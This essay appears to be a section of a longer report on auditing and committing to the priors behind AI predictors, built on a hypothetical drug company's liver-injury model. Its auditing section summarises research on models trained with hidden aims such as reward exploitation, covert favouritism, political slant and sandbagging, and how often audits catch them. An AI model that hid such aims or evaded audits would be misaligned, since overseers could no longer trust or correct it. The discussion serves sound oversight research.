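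1. The program picks the general features of a dataset, such as its number of rows and columns.
2. It draws a random causal graph, which specifies which quantities depend on which others.
3. It feeds random noise into the graph and calculates the remaining quantities with randomly chosen functions, such as small neural networks and decision trees.
4. It picks some of the quantities as the table's columns and one as the outcome to predict. It may also distort or delete values to imitate messy real data.
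5. It hides the outcome in some rows. The network sees the rest of the table and gives probabilities for the hidden outcomes.
6. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average of −log q, where q is the probability that the network gave to the correct outcome.

Hollmann and colleagues repeated this for about 130 million invented datasets. The finished network takes a real table and makes its predictions in one pass, without changing its weights.

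The chemist's example shows why this training produces Bayesian answers. Suppose the program generates 1,000 compounds and makes a quarter of them toxic. With the same cell test as before, 225 of the 250 toxic compounds and 75 of the 750 harmless ones test positive. If the network assigns each compound that tests positive a 75 per cent chance of being toxic, its average penalty over these 300 compounds is 0.56. The penalty would be 0.69 for an answer of 50 per cent and 0.65 for 90 per cent. The best answer is the posterior, even though Bayes' rule is not written into the training. If the developer edits the program so that only 1 per cent of compounds are toxic, the best answer falls to about 8 per cent.

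The prior is therefore easy to find if the developer publishes the program. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that TabPFN's uncertainty is closely tied to the prior its designers chose. In the toxicity example, a reader who wondered why the network gave 8 per cent could look up the line of the program that sets the share of toxic compounds.

Real programs of this kind have many settings, and the reasons for them may be less clear. Hollmann and colleagues tried random combinations of settings and judged them by how well the resulting networks performed on a set of development datasets. A reader may see the value of such a setting and find no reason for it except that it scored well. A drug company could choose development datasets that favour its products, so its registration should list the datasets, as Hollmann and colleagues' paper does.

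The program also doesn't include adjustments made to the network's output. By default, TabPFN divides the logarithms from which it calculates probabilities by 0.9, which moves the probabilities away from 50 per cent. Hollmann and colleagues do this to make the probabilities more accurate, but it would turn an 11 per cent risk into about 9 per cent, which would get a drug past a guardrail with a 10 per cent threshold.

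#### Which developers publish the program?

In *From Synthetic Priors to Model Behavior*, Zhao, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tried to obtain the programs behind several models for tables. They found that most developers release the trained network and the code to run it, but not enough detail to repeat the training.

| Model | What the developer provides | What an outsider can do with the prior |
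|---|---|---|
| TabICL, versions 1 and 2 | Training code, including the program | Run it exactly |
| Mitra and TabSwift | A detailed description in a paper | Build an approximate copy |
| TabPFN | Weights and a more general description | Infer it from the network's answers |
| TabPFN-3-Plus | Online access or a commercial licence | Infer it from the network's answers, on the developer's terms |

Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) lists eight improvements to the program that generates its training data, including new ways to generate causal graphs and more realistic imitations of data collected over time. Researchers can download the network, but the licence forbids commercial use of the network's outputs. Prior Labs also offers a tutorial on building a miniature version, starting with a program that generates random tables. The tutorial helps outsiders understand the method, but they can't run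 the prior behind the full model.

Outsiders who have the program itself can generate as many examples as they like and see which kinds of data the prior makes likely. Zhao and colleagues generated 1,024 datasets from each of four programs and described each dataset with 21 numbers, such as the share of missing values and how rare the rarest outcome was. They counted a real dataset as covered if it was closer to one of the generated datasets than that generated dataset's fifth-nearest generated neighbour was. On one collection of classification problems, the program for TabICL's second version covered 58 per cent of the real datasets, while their copy of TabSwift's program covered none.

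An outsider could use the same approach to check whether the liver-injury company's program ever generates a simulated drug that harms one patient in 10,000. If it never does, the network has not been trained to recognise one. But the 21 numbers don't describe what the columns mean, so a program could match real data on all of them and still attribute injuries to the illness too often.

It is also hard to tell how much the program affects a network's performance on real data. Zhao and colleagues found that models with better coverage usually predicted better, but this was largely because one model, TabICL's second version, ranked first on both. *Shaping the Prior* (2026) points out that TabPFN's second version changed both the prior and the network's architecture, so nobody can attribute its improvement to the prior alone. Separating the two effects would require training networks that differ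 only in the program.

A published program may also fail to describe the finished network. *TabICLv2* (2026) cites evidence that further training on real datasets can improve TabPFN's second version, but the program no longer describes the whole prior after that training. Even without further training, the network only approximates Bayesian reasoning. Zhao and colleagues cite a study by Klötergens and colleagues in which the tabular models gave probabilities that contradicted one another. For example, a network might imply a 20 per cent chance that two things are both true if a user asks about them in one order and 18 per cent in the other, although no single prior can produce both answers.

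### Asking a language model for a prior

A developer without a suitable record of earlier cases can ask a language model to suggest a prior. If the developer published the suggested numbers, customers could read and replace them as easily as handwritten ones. But customers couldn't read the reason for the numbers, because it lies in the language model's weights.

Whoever describes the problem to a model has a lot of control over the prior it gives, even when the model follows its instructions correctly. *LLM-Prior* (2025) asked a model for a prior on how often a coin lands heads. With no background information, the model treated all rates as equally likely. When the prompt expressed confidence that the coin was fair, the model gave a prior worth five heads and five tails. When the prompt described a coin biased towards heads, it gave one worth 18 heads and two tails. After eight heads in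 ten real tosses, these priors put the chance of heads on the next toss at 75, 65 and 87 per cent respectively.

Asking the model to justify its priors gives readers limited help. *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics* (2025) uses a prompt that requests at least two sets of priors, with reasons for each and a comparison of their strengths and weaknesses. Readers can check these reasons against published evidence. However, the researchers refined this prompt over several rounds, and a company could refine a prompt until the model gave the prior the company wanted.

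#### How good are the suggestions?

*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) asked eleven models 400 questions about health, personality and jobs. For each question, the model gave an estimate and a range that should contain the true value 95 per cent of the time. The ranges contained it between 9 and 44 per cent of the time. Larger models were more accurate, but longer reasoning gave no consistent improvement.

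The errors were sometimes mostly in one direction. On questions from a US health survey, the median estimate was 18 per cent, while the true median was 40 per cent. A similar tendency to underestimate side effects would benefit a drug company, which could truthfully say that it took the prior from a neutral model. Hobor and colleagues corrected the overconfidence by widening the ranges until they were well calibrated on questions with known answers. For a new type of drug, there may be no such questions.

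Repeating the question doesn't help much either. Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, asked Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite how strongly various measurements affect an outcome, such as the progress of diabetes. The models' errors had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, reworded prompts and the two companies' models. Averaging 20 answers was no more accurate than using one.

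A developer who overlooked this correlation could make a poor prior look very reliable. Suppose each answer has a standard error of 1 and the errors have a correlation of 0.95. The average of 20 answers then has a standard error of 0.98, but a formula that treats the answers as independent gives 0.22. In the coin example, new background information changed the prior greatly, whereas Zou and Liu's rewordings repeated the same mistakes. Collecting suggestions from many phrasings therefore gives little protection against a mistake the models share or a slanted description.

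Zou and Liu also replaced the names of the measurements with labels such as "feature 1". Claude then gave the same uninformative prior every time, so its earlier suggestions must have depended on the names. An auditor could test the liver-injury company's prior in a similar way, by repeating the request with the drug's name hidden or changed to a rival drug's. If the prior changed, the model would be relying on something associated with the name, which might be medical evidence or advertising.

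In small datasets, the suggested priors improved predictions on six of 18 problems chosen by a fixed rule and worsened them on four. Letting the data determine how much weight to give the suggestion reduced the damage from a badly wrong one, compared with a standard weak prior, to about a quarter. The company could register this weighting rule, but it wouldn't help with a drug that has almost no data.

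### When the weights are the prior

The company could also give a language model the trial record and ask directly whether the drug caused the injuries. The model's weights would then determine which explanations it considers and the probability it gives each one. If the company published the weights, anyone with enough computing power could run the model, but they couldn't look up its prior probability that the drug was the cause.

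One way to estimate the prior is to work backwards from the model's answers. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) does this for artificial data and for questions about social stereotypes. In the chemist's example, suppose a model assigns a compound with a positive test an 8.3 per cent chance of being toxic, or odds of 1 to 11. The test has a Bayes factor of 9, so dividing the odds by 9 gives prior odds of 1 to 99, or a prior of 1 per cent.

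This calculation assumes that the model weighs the evidence correctly. A model with a prior of 25 per cent would give the same answer if it mistakenly treated a positive test as evidence that the compound was harmless, with a Bayes factor of about 0.27. An auditor could try to distinguish these cases by asking for a probability before mentioning the test. But a model's stated probabilities may differ from the ones it uses to generate text. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) describes three ways to obtain probabilities from a language model: ask for them, read them from its internal scores, or sample many answers and count. Anyone registering a prior would have to specify which method they used.

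The range of hypotheses is even harder to establish, because outsiders can only sample what the model proposes. If 3,000 samples for one question never mention a contaminated test kit, an auditor can be about 95 per cent confident that the model proposes it less than once in 1,000 samples for that question, but needs a new set of samples for the next one.

#### Where the Scientist AI fits

The Scientist AI that Bengio and colleagues describe combines a readable prior with trained networks, the Predictor and the Explainer, that are much harder to read. Outsiders could examine the prior if the developer supplied an exact formula. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) said the posterior assumes that "somebody gives us a fairly uninformed flat prior".

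Like TabPFN, the Scientist AI has a written prior and a network that learns to approximate the answers that follow from it. TabPFN's prior is a program that invents tables, so outsiders can easily generate examples from it and check the network against them. The Scientist AI's prior covers far more than tables, and Bengio and colleagues accept that calculating its exact posterior is usually infeasible. Outsiders could therefore compare the Predictor with the written prior only on problems small enough to solve exactly.

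The Explainer's statements could also reveal what the system believes, because they are in ordinary language and training penalises an explanation that doesn't support its conclusion. Bengio and colleagues expect this to expose any belief the system can put into words. They acknowledge that the weights could also contain beliefs it can't put into words, and that their design only partly solves this problem. They rely on the separate argument that a dangerous Predictor would need many coordinated errors, but a small commercial slant on a few drugs might not.

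### What auditors find in the weights

In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to have a hidden aim of exploiting flaws in the scoring system used in its training, then asked four teams to investigate it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that the three teams with the model's weights and training data found the aim, while the fourth, which had neither, failed. This suggests that access matters a great deal, but with only four teams it can't show whether the weights or the data mattered more.

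Sheshadri and colleagues then ran a much larger test. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and had an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 audit them. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each attempt, and the attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

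When the agent could only chat with the models, it succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts. The best tool, which used a second model to write many varied prompts, raised this to 58 per cent. Tools that examined the inside of the network helped with some models but did less well overall. For the hardest group of models to audit, the success rate averaged 22 per cent across all tools.

One of the hidden behaviours resembled the steering a drug company might attempt. The model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. Ordinary chat rarely revealed this, and none of the tools for inspecting the network's internals helped. But a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation kept producing users from Anthropic. The agent followed this clue and found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, depending on how the model had been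 trained.

Extra information could also mislead the agent. One tool altered the model's internal values to make it more honest, but the model then admitted to faults it didn't have. The agent followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22 per cent. An auditor who receives billions of published weights must also decide which signals matter.

These figures might be too optimistic or too pessimistic for a commercial predictor. The agent knew that every model had something to find, and it had ten guesses, whereas a real auditor may be examining a network with nothing hidden. But the agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, was a small model even when Sheshadri and colleagues used it, and a stronger one might find more. False alarms are also a problem. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that a team looking for models that hid their abilities classified only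 one of five correctly, and two of five after receiving more powerful methods.

In *How to train your model organism* (2026), which is closer to the medical case, an AI agent looked for biases that researchers had planted in clinical models. It found racial bias more often than gender bias, and gender bias more often than age bias. It did much better when a model readily stated its bias. A slanted prior for liver injury might never appear in words, since it would only make some probabilities a little too low. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that researchers also don't know how well results on planted behaviours apply to those that arise naturally in training.

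An auditor of the liver-injury predictor does have the advantage of knowing what the company would gain from. The auditor could submit the same 100 trial records twice, once naming the company's drug and once naming a rival's. If the company's name lowered the log-odds by 0.3, an answer of 48 per cent would fall to 41 per cent, and a consistent gap of this size would be easy to notice. The test would fail if the slant depended on something the auditor didn't vary, such as the drug's chemical family. Theorists have also proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can detect certain kinds of planted behaviour, in some cases even with full access to the weights.

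### The two constants in Dual_EC

Even two published numbers can hide something. In 2006, NIST approved Dual_EC_DRBG, an NSA-supported method for generating the random numbers that encryption needs. The method used two public points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, and the standard didn't show how they were chosen.

In 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out that there is always a number d such that P = dQ, and that anyone who knows d can see a short stretch of the generator's output and predict the rest. Calculating d from P and Q is infeasible, but someone who picks d first can easily produce a matching pair of points. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell from the published P and Q whether the NSA knew d.

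The question stayed open until 2013, when news reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden indicated that the NSA had deliberately weakened the standard. NIST then advised against using the method and removed it from its recommendations in 2014. The designers could have prevented most of the suspicion by deriving Q from the hash of a public text, because they could not have chosen such a Q to match a known d. Users couldn't tell from the constant itself where it came from, so they would have needed an account of its origin that they could check.

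Juniper Networks used the method in its firewalls with its own value for the constant Q. In 2015 the company disclosed that it had found unauthorised code, and researchers discovered that somebody had replaced Q in 2012. If Juniper had published a commitment to its value, customers could have detected the replacement, but they would still not have known whether the original was safe.

### Committing to the weights or to the recipe

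A developer with a learned prior can commit to the finished weights or to the recipe, meaning the data, the code and the random seed that produce them. Each commitment lets outsiders test different things:

| What an outsider wants to know | With the weights | With the recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Did this network produce the answer? | Yes, by rerunning it or checking a proof | Only after training the network again |
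| What would it say about another drug? | Yes, by asking it | Only after training the network again |
| Which data did the developer leave out? | No | Yes, if the recipe lists exclusions |
| Would another reasonable choice change the answer? | No | Yes, by changing the recipe and training again |
| Did the developer pick the best of many seeds? | No | Yes, if the seed had to come from a public draw |
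| Does the network have a hidden slant? | Sometimes, through an audit | Sometimes, by searching the data |

If the company had excluded the older trials, someone with only the weights could confirm the answer of 29 per cent but couldn't tell whether it was reasonable. Someone with the recipe could see the exclusion, put the trials back and retrain the network.

The recipe also restricts the developer more, by the counting argument. But a short recipe can still produce a network that behaves in ways its developer didn't expect, so reading the recipe can't replace querying the network.

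Outsiders can use a recipe only if they can afford the training. Hollmann and colleagues trained TabPFN's second version in about two weeks on eight consumer graphics processors, which a university department could afford. For a large language model, both the cost and the dataset are problems. Auditors can search trillions of words for a drug's name and read any document they find, but they can't predict the combined effect of all the documents. The developer may also be unable to publish the dataset because it contains private medical records or copyrighted texts.

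A program that invents its data avoids these legal problems, because the program and its seed can recreate every dataset. Outsiders can also use it to compare the weights with the recipe without training anything. They can run the program again, give the new datasets to the published network, and compare its answers with the correct ones. In the chemist's example, about 75 per cent of the invented compounds with positive tests should be toxic. If the network gives them all a probability of 50 per cent, the program does not describe the network's prior. This check would find a general mismatch, but it could miss a bias that affects only a few real drugs that the program never imitates.

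A developer should therefore commit to both the weights and the recipe, and show that the recipe produced the weights. Where training is too expensive to repeat and too large to prove, a regulator could ask for the most readable form of prior that can answer the question. That could be a page of percentages for three possible causes of liver injury, or a published program with a network trained on its output for predictions from patient records. If the question needs a general language model, outsiders have to rely mainly on audits. In Sheshadri and colleagues' test, audits with the best tool still missed the hidden behaviour in 42 per cent of attempts.

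## Can later events expose a bad prior, and may it then be changed?

Outsiders who can't find a bias by examining a predictor can wait and compare its answers with what happens. This test is fair if the developer committed to the prior in advance, because a developer can't fit a prior to events that haven't happened yet. But if the predictor fails, its users will want a better one, and every revision gives the developer another chance to bias its answers.

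### Earthquake forecasts that nobody could adjust

Seismologists often test a model on past earthquakes, which the modeller may already know about. A more careful method is to build the model on the earlier part of the record and test it on the later part. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Geophysical Insights for Earthquake Forecasting* (2025) calls this pseudo-prospective testing and warns that knowledge of the later earthquakes can still influence the modeller indirectly. In a prospective test, the modeller makes the forecast before the earthquakes happen.

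A large prospective test of earthquake forecasts began in California on 1 January 2006. Its organisers invited competing models instead of trying to agree on one, and scored the forecasts over the next five years. *Assessment of Point Process Models for Earthquake Forecasting* (2013) points out that this design nearly eliminates concern about overfitting, or tailoring a model to accidents in data it has already seen. The experiment grew into the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), which started work in 2007. *The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability* (Schorlemmer, Werner and colleagues, 2018) reports that by 2018 CSEP had testing centres in California, New Zealand, Japan and Europe and was testing more than 400 models and versions of models.

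Before a CSEP experiment starts, the participants agree on the region, the earthquake catalogue, the format of the forecasts and the scoring method. Modellers must specify their forecasts "with zero degrees of freedom", as Schorlemmer and colleagues put it. *A benchmark database of ten years of prospective next-day earthquake forecasts* (Serafini, Bayona and colleagues, 2025) describes how this worked in California. Research groups gave their code to the testing centre, which checked that it ran reliably and then ran it every day without them. At midnight, each program read the record of earthquakes so far and forecast how many would occur in each cell of a grid over the next 24 hours. The modellers' parameters stayed the same as the record grew. A committed predictor could work in much the same way, keeping its prior fixed while it receives new data.

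*Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with prospective decadal observations in California* (Bayona, Serafini and colleagues, August 2026) reports the main results. It scored 51,625 forecasts that 27 models had made between 2007 and 2018, when California had 597 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more. The table shows how 21 of the models did. The other six covered only larger earthquakes.

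| What the forecasts had to match | Models that passed, out of 21 |
|---|---|
| Number of earthquakes, if each occurs independently | 2 |
| Number of earthquakes, allowing for clusters | 20 |
| Locations | 15 |
| Magnitudes | 20 |

The first two rows use the same forecasts and the same earthquakes. One model forecast 678 earthquakes over 11 years, and 579 occurred. The model fails a test that assumes earthquakes strike independently, because if its forecast were correct, the total would fall between about 627 and 729 in 95 per cent of cases. But earthquakes cluster, which makes the total more variable, and the model passes a test that allows for this. The second test is more realistic, but its wide margins also let weaker models pass.

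A developer who could choose between such tests afterwards could report whichever result it preferred. The reported share of models that matched the number of earthquakes in the California study also changed, from about a quarter in the preprint, *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with decadal prospective observations in California*, to about 95 per cent in the published paper. A registration for an AI predictor should therefore include the scoring rule as well as the prior.

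The experiment also exposed specific faults. One model forecast about 44 per cent too many earthquakes, possibly because its designers had calibrated it on a period with several large ones. A drug company could make the same mistake by basing its prior on an unusual group of trials. Another model's program forecast earthquakes at about 4,600 times the rate stated in the model's description, and Bayona and colleagues recommend a review of the code. Freezing the program left this error uncorrected for years but also preserved the evidence of it.

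Every model available at the time forecast too few earthquakes for the days when four major sequences began. In the two weeks after three of those days, more than 80 per cent of the models matched the daily counts. A predictor can therefore have a good overall record and still fail on the few days when people most need a warning.

Later models can also be compared with the archived ones. Serafini, Werner and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluation of 10 Years of UCERF3-ETAS Next-day Forecasts* that a newer California model outperformed all the archived models in most periods. However, its designers could have known about the earthquakes used in the comparison, so this is weaker evidence than success on future earthquakes would be. Iturrieta, Bayona and colleagues evaluated Italian forecasts over a similar period in *Evaluation of a Decade-Long Prospective Earthquake Forecasting Experiment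 in Italy*.

### Betting against the predictor

Seismologists can count hundreds of earthquakes of the same kind, but an AI predictor may answer a different sort of question every day, which makes it harder to collect enough similar cases for an ordinary statistical test. Testing by betting avoids this problem. Vovk (2024) notes in *Multiple testing in game-theoretic probability* that the forecaster being tested can be a scientific theory, a computer program or a person.

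A challenger starts with one unit of play money and stakes all of it on each question:

1. The predictor publishes its probability p that an event will happen.
2. Before the outcome is known, the challenger names a different probability, q.
3. If the event happens, the challenger's money is multiplied by q/p. If it doesn't, the money is multiplied by (1 − q)/(1 − p).

Each multiplier is a Bayes factor, the challenger's probability for the actual outcome divided by the predictor's. If the predictor's probability p for an event is right and the challenger's is q, the average multiplier is p × q/p + (1 − p) × (1 − q)/(1 − p), which equals 1 for any choice of q. In that case, no strategy gives the challenger an expected profit.

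This limits how often a challenger can make a large profit by luck. Suppose the challenger stops at 20 units. If the chance of ever getting there were more than 5 per cent, the challenger would finish with more than 0.05 × 20 = 1 unit on average, which is impossible against correct probabilities. The chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20 is therefore at most 5 per cent. This is a case of Ville's inequality, which *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) places at the centre of a family of new statistical methods.

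The word "ever" matters because researchers often look at their results early. In a survey that Ramdas and colleagues cite, 56 per cent of psychologists admitted to checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data. This raises the error rate of an ordinary significance test. A challenger can check the score after every question and stop at any time without weakening the guarantee. *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data* (2026) restates the result and notes that the outcomes don't have to be independent either.

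#### How long a test takes

Suppose the predictor says 50 per cent for a series of questions, but the events happen 70 per cent of the time. A challenger who bets on 70 per cent multiplies the money by 1.4 after each event and by 0.6 after each non-event. The money grows by multiplication, so the useful average is that of the logarithm:

0.7 × ln 1.4 + 0.3 × ln 0.6 = 0.082

Reaching 20 units requires a total of ln 20, or about 3.0, which takes about 36 questions at 0.082 per question. Luck can shorten or lengthen the test. The challenger finishes with 38 units if 26 of the 36 events happen, but with only 16 if 25 happen.

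Suppose the predictor gives a disaster a probability of 0.1 per cent when the true figure is 1 per cent. A challenger who bets on 1 per cent multiplies the money by 10 after a disaster and loses just under 1 per cent of it each time there is no disaster. The logarithm of the money grows by 0.014 per question on average, so the test takes about 213 questions. At a rate of 1 per cent, about two disasters will occur over those questions. The table adds three other cases, two of them based on the liver-injury company's answers.

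| Stated probability | True frequency | Resolved questions needed | Events in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 36 | 25 |
| 29% | 48% | 37 | 18 |
| 41% | 48% | 300 | 144 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 213 | 2 |
| 0.5% | 1% | 1,541 | 15 |

The second row corresponds to the company's exclusion of older trials, which lowered an answer from 48 to 29 per cent. If the company launched three such drugs a year, a challenger would need about 12 years to expose that bias. A seven-point bias would take a century to expose. For rare disasters, exposure depends more on the number of disasters than on the number of questions. A predictor that understates a risk tenfold will be exposed after about two disasters, whatever the exact risk, but one that understates it by half will be exposed only after about 15. A betting test can therefore discredit a guardrail, but it can't replace checks made before people rely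 on it.

#### Who bets, and how boldly

The challenger has to guess the true frequency. In the first case, one who bets on 60 per cent needs about 49 questions instead of 36, while one who bets on 90 per cent tends to lose money, even though 90 per cent is on the same side of the predictor's figure as the truth. A cautious challenger can put half the money on 70 per cent and half on 30 per cent. The test then takes about 45 questions, and it also works if the predictor's error is in the opposite direction.

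A developer could object that one of its many challengers was bound to win. *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019) describes a similar problem, in which a scientist bets a dollar on each of 20 experiments, loses the first 19 bets and gets back 20 dollars on the last. The scientist only broke even, so the experiments together provide no evidence. A registry would need to record every challenger before the betting starts, as it would every sealed forecast, and count all their stakes together.

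A successful bet shows that the predictor's probabilities were wrong, but not why. The fault could lie in the prior, a missing hypothesis, the data or a network that calculates the posterior badly. To look for a deliberate slant, a challenger can place one series of bets on the company's own drugs and another on its rivals'. If only the first series makes money, the cause is less likely to be a general weakness in the predictor.

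### Questions that outcomes can't settle

A bet can be settled only when somebody can establish what happened. The liver-injury company answers questions about whether a drug caused the injuries in its trials, and many such cases never reach a clear verdict. A bad prior that affects only the unresolved cases could go undetected indefinitely. If the company also pays for the investigations, it could pursue the cases likely to clear its drugs and leave the others open. The company should state in its registration who decides each question, on what evidence and by what date.

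Questions about actions that nobody took are harder still, because when a guardrail withholds an answer, no one learns whether that answer would have done harm. Self-fulfilling forecasts are difficult for a different reason, which is that they always come true. For the startup founder, forecasts of 10 and 90 per cent would both prove correct, so a challenger could win nothing from either, and no one could tell from the outcome whether the developer chose the forecast that suited it.

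Other questions do resolve, but too late. Schorlemmer and colleagues note that nobody can wait for the end of a 50-year forecast before using it, and that some ideas about large earthquakes could take centuries to test in a single region. But one earthquake is enough to refute a model that ruled it out, just as any event refutes a predictor that gave it zero probability.

They suggest a partial remedy, which is to test components of a model or restate it in terms of things people can observe. The liver-injury company could forecast how many patients in its next randomised trial will have liver injuries with the drug and how many without it. The answers would arrive within a year or two. But if the company knows which of its questions will resolve, it can be accurate on those and slanted on the rest. A regulator could make this riskier for the company by waiting until it has answered, then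 choosing some of the unresolved cases by lottery and paying for a full investigation of each.

### Drawing the test after the commitment

An auditor who already holds cases with known answers can test a model without waiting for future events. But a developer who knows the test cases in advance can build a model that does well on them and badly elsewhere. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that test data must be independent of both the committed model and its training data. To secure this, they use the same order of steps as Liang and colleagues' proof of a test score: the developer commits to the model, the auditor draws fresh cases at random, and the developer then gives a zero-knowledge proof that the model meets the required standard on them.

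Luck and colleagues also calculate how many cases the auditor needs. Suppose the auditor wants a model that is wrong at most 10 per cent of the time, draws 10,000 cases, and passes any model that gets at most 12 per cent of them wrong. The 2-point margin allows for chance variation in the sample. The probability that the measured error rate differs from the true one by more than a margin δ is at most 2 × exp(−2nδ²), where n is the number of cases. In this example it is less than 1 in 1,000, so the auditor will almost certainly pass a model that meets the standard and fail one whose true error rate is above 14 per cent. Halving the margin to 1 point requires four times as many cases.

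The guarantee covers the average over the population the auditor draws from. If a company slanted 20 of every 10,000 answers, the error rate would rise by at most 0.2 percentage points, far too little to notice. The auditor should therefore draw a separate sample from the questions in which the company has a stake. That may be impossible for a narrow subject. The liver-injury company, for example, could find only 40 earlier drugs with settled cases.

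An auditor also can't reuse cases the developer has seen, because they are no longer independent of the next model the developer builds. Each revised version therefore needs a new draw of cases, which recent events can supply for some predictors. The 2025 earthquake review describes delayed prospective testing, in which testers isolate a model from everything that happened after its forecast date. An auditor could do the same with a network committed last year, provided that the network has no access to later news or records.

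### When the data contradict the prior

Data can cast doubt on a prior well before a challenger wins a bet. Statisticians call it prior-data conflict when the observed data would be very surprising if the prior were right. Suppose a drug company finds a side effect in 8 of 400 adults and then tests 100 children. If it gives the adult data full weight, its prior implies about a 7 per cent chance of five or more cases among the children, and about a 1 in 2,600 chance of ten or more. Five cases would be mildly surprising, but ten would suggest that children react differently from adults and that the company should not have used this prior.

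The posterior alone doesn't give this warning. Suppose the chemist from the first example tests 20 compounds and every one comes out positive. With a prior of 25 per cent, Bayes' rule gives each compound a 75 per cent chance of being toxic, which doesn't look odd. But the chemist's assumptions imply that only 30 per cent of tests should be positive, so the chance of 20 positives in a row is 0.3²⁰, or about 1 in 29 billion. The chemist should suspect a cause outside the hypothesis space, such as contaminated test kits.

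*Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (Gelman and Shalizi, 2010) argues that scientists should treat the prior as a part of the model that evidence can discredit. In practice, this kind of check means simulating data from the fitted model, comparing them with the real data, and changing the model if they don't match. The paper objects to the usual view, in which a Bayesian analysis ends with the posterior and all learning consists of shifting probability between hypotheses, because this works only if one of the hypotheses is exactly true. An idealised Bayesian reasoner is certain that one is, but the scientist who wrote the hypotheses down usually knows that none of them is.

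Their own research on American voters went this way. They began with a model in which income had the same effect on voting in every state. Graphs showed that the model didn't fit, so they let the effect vary by state and found that rich and poor voters differed much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. After the 2008 election, that model failed too, and they extended it again. They never calculated the probability that any of the models was true.

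Some people who work with Bayesian methods do not accept this account. Gelman and Shalizi report meeting statisticians who thought a subjective prior could not and should not be tested. According to *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019), Gelman acknowledges that the philosophy is underdeveloped. For a public predictor, though, the case for checking the prior is strong, because users have no reason to share the developer's beliefs and need to know when those beliefs fit the world badly.

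Gelman and Shalizi spent months adjusting their model and looking at the results. A company that did the same could stop as soon as a version favoured its drug. It could also look for conflict between the prior and the data only when it disliked an answer. For example, it would have every reason to study the prior closely if ten children had the side effect, but might not check it at all if none did.

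To prevent this, a developer should register the checks along with the prior. The developer would name the quantities to compare and set a threshold for how surprising a result has to be, which would be the same for good and bad news. Passing the checks does not prove that a prior is good. A prior that treated every number of cases from 0 to 100 as equally likely would give ten or more cases a 90 per cent chance, and hardly any result could contradict it. A developer could choose such a vague prior to avoid embarrassment, so the checks need to be read together with the predictor's accuracy.

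### Revising a committed prior

A developer who has committed to a prior may still replace it if it fails, but can't pretend that the new prior was there all along. Three arrangements would help users tell a correction from a convenient change. Readers of scientific papers often can't tell the two apart when researchers depart from their plans without saying so.

#### Dated versions

Each revision should have its own commitment, date, version number and stated reason. The company should label every answer with the version that produced it. When it releases a new version, it should rerun the earlier questions and publish the answers that change. A customer who relied on 29 per cent would then learn that the company now says 48.

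Version numbers create a loophole if every version starts with a clean record. Suppose a predictor keeps giving a probability of 50 per cent when the true one is 70, and the company replaces it after every 20 questions. A challenger's money would typically grow about fivefold against each version. If the challenger had to start again from one unit each time, the company could go on for years without anyone reaching 20. The challenger should be allowed to carry the winnings over, which would typically turn one unit into about 27 after two versions. The 5 per cent limit still holds, because each bet is fair if the probability stated for that question is right, whichever version stated it. *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* makes the same point with a weather forecaster who decides on a whim each day what to forecast.

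#### Old and new side by side

A new version will usually fit the past better than the old one, because its designers have seen more of the past. Comparing them fairly means running both and scoring them on later events. CSEP did this with two California models that differed only in how widely they spread the expected earthquakes around past ones. Both ran from 2012, and between 2013 and 2016 the newer one forecast significantly better. When the centre had to replace an ageing program called STEP, the new version ran alongside it for more than two years before the old one stopped.

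A bet can also compare the two versions. Suppose the liver-injury company's old version gives a probability of 29 per cent for each of ten new drugs and its new version gives 48, and investigators later blame six of the ten. Betting according to the new version's probabilities at the old version's odds would have multiplied the stake by (0.48/0.29)⁶ × (0.52/0.71)⁴, or about 6. This is moderate evidence for the change and, unlike the company's own explanation for it, comes from cases that neither version could have used.

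Running the old and new versions side by side is particularly useful for a learned prior, because retraining a network to correct one error may change its answers on unrelated subjects. Both versions should answer a fixed, published list of questions so that outsiders can see what else changed.

Waiting for evidence can cause harm if the old version misses a real danger. A reasonable compromise would let the company raise its estimates of harm for its own drugs immediately but make it wait before lowering them. The company gains from raising the alarm about a rival's drugs, so there it should be free to lower its estimates immediately but have to wait before raising them, unless an independent body such as a regulator agrees that the danger is urgent.

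#### Changes approved in advance

Makers of medical devices that contain AI often want to update them after approval, and the US drug regulator, the FDA, already has a procedure for this. Under its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can submit a plan for future changes together with the device. The plan describes the changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effects. If the agency accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. The guidance also explains when a change still needs a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

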